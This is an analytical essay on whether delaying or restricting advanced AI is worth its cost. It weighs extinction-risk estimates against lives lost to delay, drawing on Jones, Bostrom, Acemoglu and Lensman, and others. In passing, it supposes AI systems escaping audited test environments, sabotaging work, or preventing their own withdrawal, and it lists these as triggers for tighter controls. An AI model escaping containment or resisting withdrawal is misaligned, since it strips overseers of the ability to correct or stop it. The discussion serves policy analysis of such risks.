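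## Weighing reduced risk against lost benefits

In the last part of the European legal test, judges use argument to decide whether a restriction is worth its burden. A government can also calculate how much a restriction would have to reduce the risk to make up for the benefits it delays.

### The break-even condition

Suppose the government counts only people now alive and gives every life equal weight. It needs six quantities.

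| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *r*₀ | Chance of human extinction without the restriction |
| *r*₁ | Chance of human extinction if the restriction works |
| *p* | Chance that the restriction works |
| *L* | Lives lost because the benefits of AI arrive later |
| *H* | Other harm that the restriction does, measured in lives |
| *N* | Number of people alive |

A restriction that works saves (*r*₀ − *r*₁) × *N* lives on average, and it works with probability *p*. It is therefore worth its cost if

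*p* × (*r*₀ − *r*₁) × *N* > *L* + *H*

Dividing both sides by *p* × *N* gives the smallest cut in risk that would justify it:

*r*₀ − *r*₁ > (*L* + *H*) / (*p* × *N*)

Suppose advanced AI would prevent 6 million deaths a year, about a tenth of the world's total, and a restriction delays it by five years but does no other harm. During the delay, 30 million people die whom AI would have saved, or about 0.37% of the 8.2 billion people alive. To save more lives on average than the delay loses, a restriction that is certain to work must cut the risk of extinction by more than 0.37 percentage points, for example from 5% to below 4.63%. If it has a one-in-five chance of working, it must cut the risk by more than 1.8 points when it works.

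All these inputs are assumptions, and changing them changes the answer a great deal.

| Deaths AI would prevent each year | Length of delay | Chance of working | Smallest worthwhile cut in risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 million | 5 years | Certain | 0.37 points |
| 6 million | 5 years | 1 in 5 | 1.8 points |
| 6 million | 1 year | 1 in 5 | 0.37 points |
| 6 million | 20 years | 1 in 2 | 2.9 points |
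| 62 million | 5 years | Certain | 3.8 points |
| 62 million | 5 years | 1 in 5 | 19 points |

The figure of 62 million covers every death in the world in a year, at the rate of 170,000 a day that Bostrom (2026) gives in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. AI could prevent that many only by ending disease, ageing and accidents altogether.

The formula includes the full loss from the delay even when the restriction fails. That is right if AI arrives late but safety researchers have learned nothing in the meantime. If the restriction fails because another country builds AI on the original date, the benefits also arrive on time, and the required cut in risk falls back to 0.37 points, unless the other country is more careless.

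The required reduction in risk also depends on counting all lives equally. A new treatment might give an elderly patient ten more years, whereas extinction would take about 40 years from the average person. If the government counted years of life instead, and each prevented death added ten years, a restriction that was certain to work would need to cut the risk by only 0.09 percentage points.

### Expert estimates of the risk

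Whether a restriction can achieve such a cut depends on the size of the initial risk, and experts disagree enormously about that. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median superforecaster (a person with an outstanding record in forecasting contests) put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%. Quartz's *The economic case for slowing down AI* cites a 2022 survey of AI experts in which the median estimate for an existential disaster was 10%. Scher and colleagues quote Dario Amodei's estimate of 10–25% for a catastrophe on the scale of human civilisation. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI think extinction is almost certain if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current methods.

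The next table applies the first case above, a five-year delay that costs 30 million lives.

| Estimated risk | Share the delay must remove if certain to work | Share it must remove if it has one chance in five |
|---|---|---|
| 0.38% | 96% | Impossible |
| 3% | 12% | 61% |
| 10% | 4% | 18% |
| 25% | 1.5% | 7% |

Two people who disagree only about the size of the risk could reach opposite conclusions about the delay. Someone who accepts the superforecasters' figure should reject the delay unless it would remove almost the whole risk, while someone who accepts 10% should support it even if it would probably fail, as long as success would remove a fifth of the risk.

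The estimates are not strictly comparable, because the tournament asked about extinction by a set date and Amodei described a broader kind of catastrophe. None of them rests on a record of similar events. A government that can't choose between them might take an average, but the highest estimates would largely determine the result. If it gave the 10% estimate a one-in-ten chance of being right and the superforecasters' estimate the remaining nine, its average would be 1.3%, more than three times the superforecasters' figure. Sceptics can fairly object that this method gives the most alarming predictions the most influence. But ignoring the high estimates would mean treating them as almost certainly wrong, which is hard to justify when many of them come from people who build the systems.

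Scher and colleagues consider even a 10% risk plainly unacceptable. They point out that the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people. This comparison is a good reason to take the risk seriously, but it does not establish how long a delay is justified, because it leaves out what people would lose by waiting.

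### Jones on growth and extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) weighs extinction against income. He supposes that using advanced AI raises consumption by 10% a year but brings a 1% chance of extinction each year. The average American consumes about $40,000 a year, and economists typically value a year of an American's life at about $250,000, roughly six times as much. The expected loss from another year of AI is therefore 1% of six years' consumption, or 6% of one year's, which is less than the 10% gain, so the risk is worth taking at first. As people grow richer, however, they value a year of life at a rising multiple of what they consume. They should stop using the AI when that multiple reaches ten, because the expected loss then equals the gain.

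How soon this happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with a coefficient of risk aversion. At a coefficient of 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing. Above 1, each doubling adds less than the one before, and wellbeing can't rise above a fixed ceiling.

| Coefficient | Years of using the AI | Consumption at the end, compared with today | Total chance of extinction |
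|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times | 2% |

If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, another year loses 12% of a year's consumption and gains 10%, so the best choice in every row is to stop immediately. Jones calls both risk figures "completely made up" and chose them to show how much the best choice depends on a difference that nobody can measure.

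The ceiling on wellbeing explains the caution in the lower rows. With a coefficient of 2 and Jones's other figures, even infinite consumption would make the average American only a sixth better off than today. No amount of wealth would then justify a risk of extinction above about 14%. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), using a model in which the danger grows with consumption, similarly concludes that people should accept very little risk when the coefficient is above 1, however much AI speeds up growth.

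Jones makes a large exception for AI that also reduces deaths from disease and ageing. Its benefits would be of the same kind as the harm, so the ceiling on the value of consumption would matter much less, and people might rationally accept a large risk. In his model, poor people should also accept more risk than rich people, because extra consumption is worth more to them. A worldwide ban would therefore impose rich people's caution on the poor, but a company that goes ahead also imposes its choice on everyone.

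Such results can also change for technical reasons. Tom Houlden extended Jones's model to include pauses in *'The AI Dilemma': An Extension for EAs* (2024). In August 2025 he reported that a coding error had kept the model from finding the best overall choice, and that the corrected version favoured a pause in some cases.

### Acemoglu and Lensman on slow adoption

Jones treats the yearly risk as known. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, ask how quickly society should adopt a risky technology when it can learn about the danger over time. In their model, firms in many sectors can switch to a more productive technology that may turn out to be harmful. The best course is usually to adopt it slowly at first and faster later.

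Acemoglu and Lensman find, surprisingly, that a technology that improves faster should spread more slowly if the possible damage is large and grows in proportion to the technology's productivity. They defend this assumed link between productivity and damage by noting that many experts expect misuse and existential risks to become more damaging as AI becomes more capable. Jones adds that the case for delay in their model also depends on the damage being partly irreversible.

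Unregulated firms adopt the technology too quickly if they don't bear all the damage. AI-generated disinformation, for example, may be profitable for a social media platform but disastrous for democracy. A single rule for all sectors helps but is generally not enough. According to Quartz, a tax on machine learning combined with restrictions in particular sectors might produce the best results. That supports graduated rules on how people use AI, but the model is less informative about AGI research, where a system could do harm before any sector has adopted it.

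*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) shows that the best rate of adoption depends heavily on how people learn about harms. If regulators can discover harms only by watching AI in use, faster adoption reveals them sooner, which is especially useful if society can withdraw the technology afterwards. Much of the evidence about chatbots has come from use. This argument for faster adoption is weak for a system that might prevent people from withdrawing it.

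### Bostrom on the timing of superintelligence

Bostrom compares superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease, because everyone alive will die without it and it might cure ageing. In his simplest model, the average person lives another 40 years without superintelligence and another 1,400 with it. If the only choice is to launch it now or never, launching raises life expectancy as long as the risk of extinction is below 97%. The 97% figure depends almost entirely on the 1,400-year assumption. If superintelligence would add only 20 years to the average life, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%.

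Few people propose waiting for ever, so Bostrom also asks how long to wait if safety research keeps reducing the risk. Let *m*₀ be the yearly death rate before superintelligence, *m*₁ the rate afterwards, and *s* the rate at which researchers reduce the risk. In the simplest version, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *s*)

If researchers reduce the risk by a tenth each year, that level is about 19%. If they halve it each year, the level is about 3%, because waiting achieves more. If they reduce it by only 1% a year, the level is 69%, because people would die during the wait while the risk barely fell.

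The tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* add further assumptions one at a time. The following results are for an initial risk of 20% that falls by a tenth each year.

| Assumptions | Best delay |
|---|---|
| Only length of life matters | 8 months |
| People also value each later year 3% less than the one before | 2.6 years |
| Life after superintelligence is also twice as good | None |
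| Extra years of life also lose value the more of them a person has | 1.1 years |

The eight-month figure depends partly on Bostrom's simplifying assumption that 2.5% of people die every year, which gives the average person 40 years to live. The true rate is about 0.76%, because most deaths come late in life, so fewer people would die during a short delay than the model implies. With the true rate, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to about 6% rather than 19%, and the best delay grows from eight months to roughly ten years.

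Bostrom's more detailed models divide the wait into the time before AGI exists and a pause between its completion and its launch. He expects safety research to speed up greatly once researchers can study the finished system, and he advises moving quickly to AGI and then slowly to launch. In one of his cases, where AGI is five years away and the initial risk is 20%, the best pause after completion is about nine months. If developers could also reach AGI sooner, the best plan is to do so at once and then pause for 1.3 years.

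This advice depends on a finished AGI being safe to study, which the Hugging Face break-in makes doubtful. Developers would also have to pause when they were closest to an enormous reward, and Bostrom notes that the leading company is at most a few months ahead of its rivals. The mathematician Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, finds the paper's support for acceleration abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy, since it leaves out future generations and the practical side effects of a pause.

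### Future generations

The comparison with surgery works for individuals but not for humanity, which can continue after everyone now alive has died. Extinction would also prevent the lives of everyone who might otherwise be born. If 74 billion future people counted as much as the 8.2 billion now alive, and a five-year delay did not harm them, the smallest reduction in risk that would justify the delay in the first example would fall from 0.37 to 0.04 percentage points. This calculation does not apply to a permanent ban, which would deprive future people of AI's benefits too.

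People who count future generations may still oppose a long delay, because humanity also faces nuclear war, engineered diseases and other dangers that AI might reduce. If these dangers carried a 0.1% risk of extinction each year and superintelligence would remove it, a five-year delay would have to cut the risk from AI by about half a percentage point to offset the added danger. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) compares risks in this way and finds that accepting a risk of a few percent from AI could easily be rational for humanity. It also finds that people who care only about their own survival should accept a higher risk, which is a reason not to leave the decision to a developer's judgement of its own interests.

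Faster, Please!'s *AI acceleration* describes an argument by Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell that faster progress usually makes humanity safer in the long run, because societies spend less time in each dangerous stage and can afford more protection as they grow richer. Whether this applies to AI depends on whether the danger comes from each year that passes or from each step of progress. Suppose progress towards safe AI takes ten steps. If every year carries a 1% risk, the total risk is about 5% for finishing in five years and 18% for finishing in 20. If each step carries a 1% risk however long it takes, the total is about 10% at either speed, and if haste makes each step more dangerous, going slowly is safer. The fear that developers will lose control of a new system is mainly about the risk in each step.

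### Irreversible mistakes and the value of waiting

Extinction is irreversible, whereas governments can end a delay that proves unnecessary. Suppose the risk is equally likely to be 0.2% or 20%, and a five-year delay would halve it in either case. If the benefits lost to the delay are equivalent to 0.37 percentage points of risk, as in the first example, delaying produces a net loss of about 0.27 points if the risk is 0.2% and a net gain of about 9.6 points if it is 20%. A government that can't tell which case it faces should therefore delay.

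Learning the true risk first would make it possible to avoid an unnecessary delay, which would save about 11 million lives on average. That would justify spending a great deal on tests, but not leaving the technology unrestricted until the results came in if a dangerous system might arrive before then.

The two mistakes are closer in size if AI would prevent all 62 million deaths a year. An unnecessary delay then loses 3.7 points, while failing to delay a dangerous technology loses 6.2. Delay is still the better choice without further evidence, but learning the true risk would save about 150 million lives on average in this case. People who expect greater benefits from AI therefore have more reason to want good tests before deciding.

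Deaths during a delay are also irreversible, and a temporary restriction may become permanent. Bostrom compares officials who keep extending a restriction to a swimmer who keeps putting off getting into cold water. Each time the launch date arrives, the immediate danger seems more important than the distant benefit, so the officials postpone again.

### Harm from the restriction itself

*H* is zero in the examples so far, which is realistic only for mild measures. Suppose that creating a system to search the world for hidden chips brings a 1% chance of lasting worldwide dictatorship, and that the government considers this half as bad as extinction. That harm is equivalent to half a percentage point of extinction risk. With a one-in-five chance of success, the smallest worthwhile cut in risk rises from 1.8 to 4.3 points.

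If Scher and colleagues are right that the present course is more likely to lead to authoritarian rule than their agreement, *H* could even be negative. Bostrom lists other ways a pause could backfire. It might push research into the military or to less careful countries, let unused chips accumulate, or discredit later warnings by coming too early. Reporting duties carry little of this danger but also reduce the risk less, so the mildest measure isn't always the best trade-off.

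### Tightening and relaxing controls

Because most of the quantities are uncertain, a government could decide in advance how it will respond as it learns more. In another model, Bostrom supposes that developers repeatedly test a finished AGI and launch it only when the results are good enough. In one case, testing lengthens the average wait from 1.3 to 3.2 years and lowers the risk at launch from 20% to 17%. In a second case, it shortens the wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years but slightly raises the risk.

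The same approach can apply to research controls. The table gives examples of evidence that should change them.

| Evidence | Response | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A model escapes from a test system that outside auditors had approved | Tighten | The risk without restrictions is higher than officials thought |
| Independent teams fail to make several increasingly capable models escape or sabotage their work | Relax | The risk is lower |
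| Inspectors find large secret projects | Improve enforcement, or end the restriction if that fails | The restriction is less likely to work |
| Narrow AI produces effective treatments for ageing | Keep the restriction for longer | Waiting costs fewer lives |
| Officials use monitoring data against political opponents | Withdraw the powers they misused | The restriction does more harm |

Publishing the conditions beforehand makes it harder for companies to explain away a bad result, and harder for officials to keep a restriction in place out of habit. The conditions need to be specific. One that refers to "several increasingly capable models", for example, would have to specify how many models, which tests, and the minimum gain in capability from one model to the next.

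The main objection is that decisive evidence may come too late. Scher and colleagues expect the hardest problems to appear only in systems so capable that people could not recover from a failure. Success with weaker models would then be a poor reason to relax, and no trigger could safely depend on proof of danger. Even Winter and Bullock, who oppose strict rules at present, warn that recruiting experts and setting up secure testing take years. Governments that begin only when the risks are unmistakable will probably be too late to respond proportionately.

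A government can respond by choosing early warning signs and accepting false alarms. Suppose that each alarm leads to a five-year delay that does as much harm as 0.37 points of added risk, and that acting on a real alarm cuts the risk by 10 points. The policy would be worthwhile even with 26 false alarms for every real one. If AI would prevent all deaths, each delay would do as much harm as 3.8 points of added risk, and the policy would be worthwhile with at most one false alarm for every real one. The government could start with shorter pauses, which do less harm, and extend them if tests confirmed the danger. It would also have to account for the public trust lost with each false alarm.

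People can still disagree after stating their conditions. If safety researchers made almost no progress during a delay, an earlier launch would usually be better under Bostrom's model, because further waiting would achieve little while people kept dying. Scher and colleagues would keep the restriction in place until the critical problems were solved. Someone who counts only people now alive and expects AI to defeat ageing has reason to prefer the earlier launch, unless the remaining risk is very high. For someone who also counts future generations, slow progress is a reason to keep waiting, as long as waiting still reduces the risk from AI by more than other dangers add to the total risk in the meantime.
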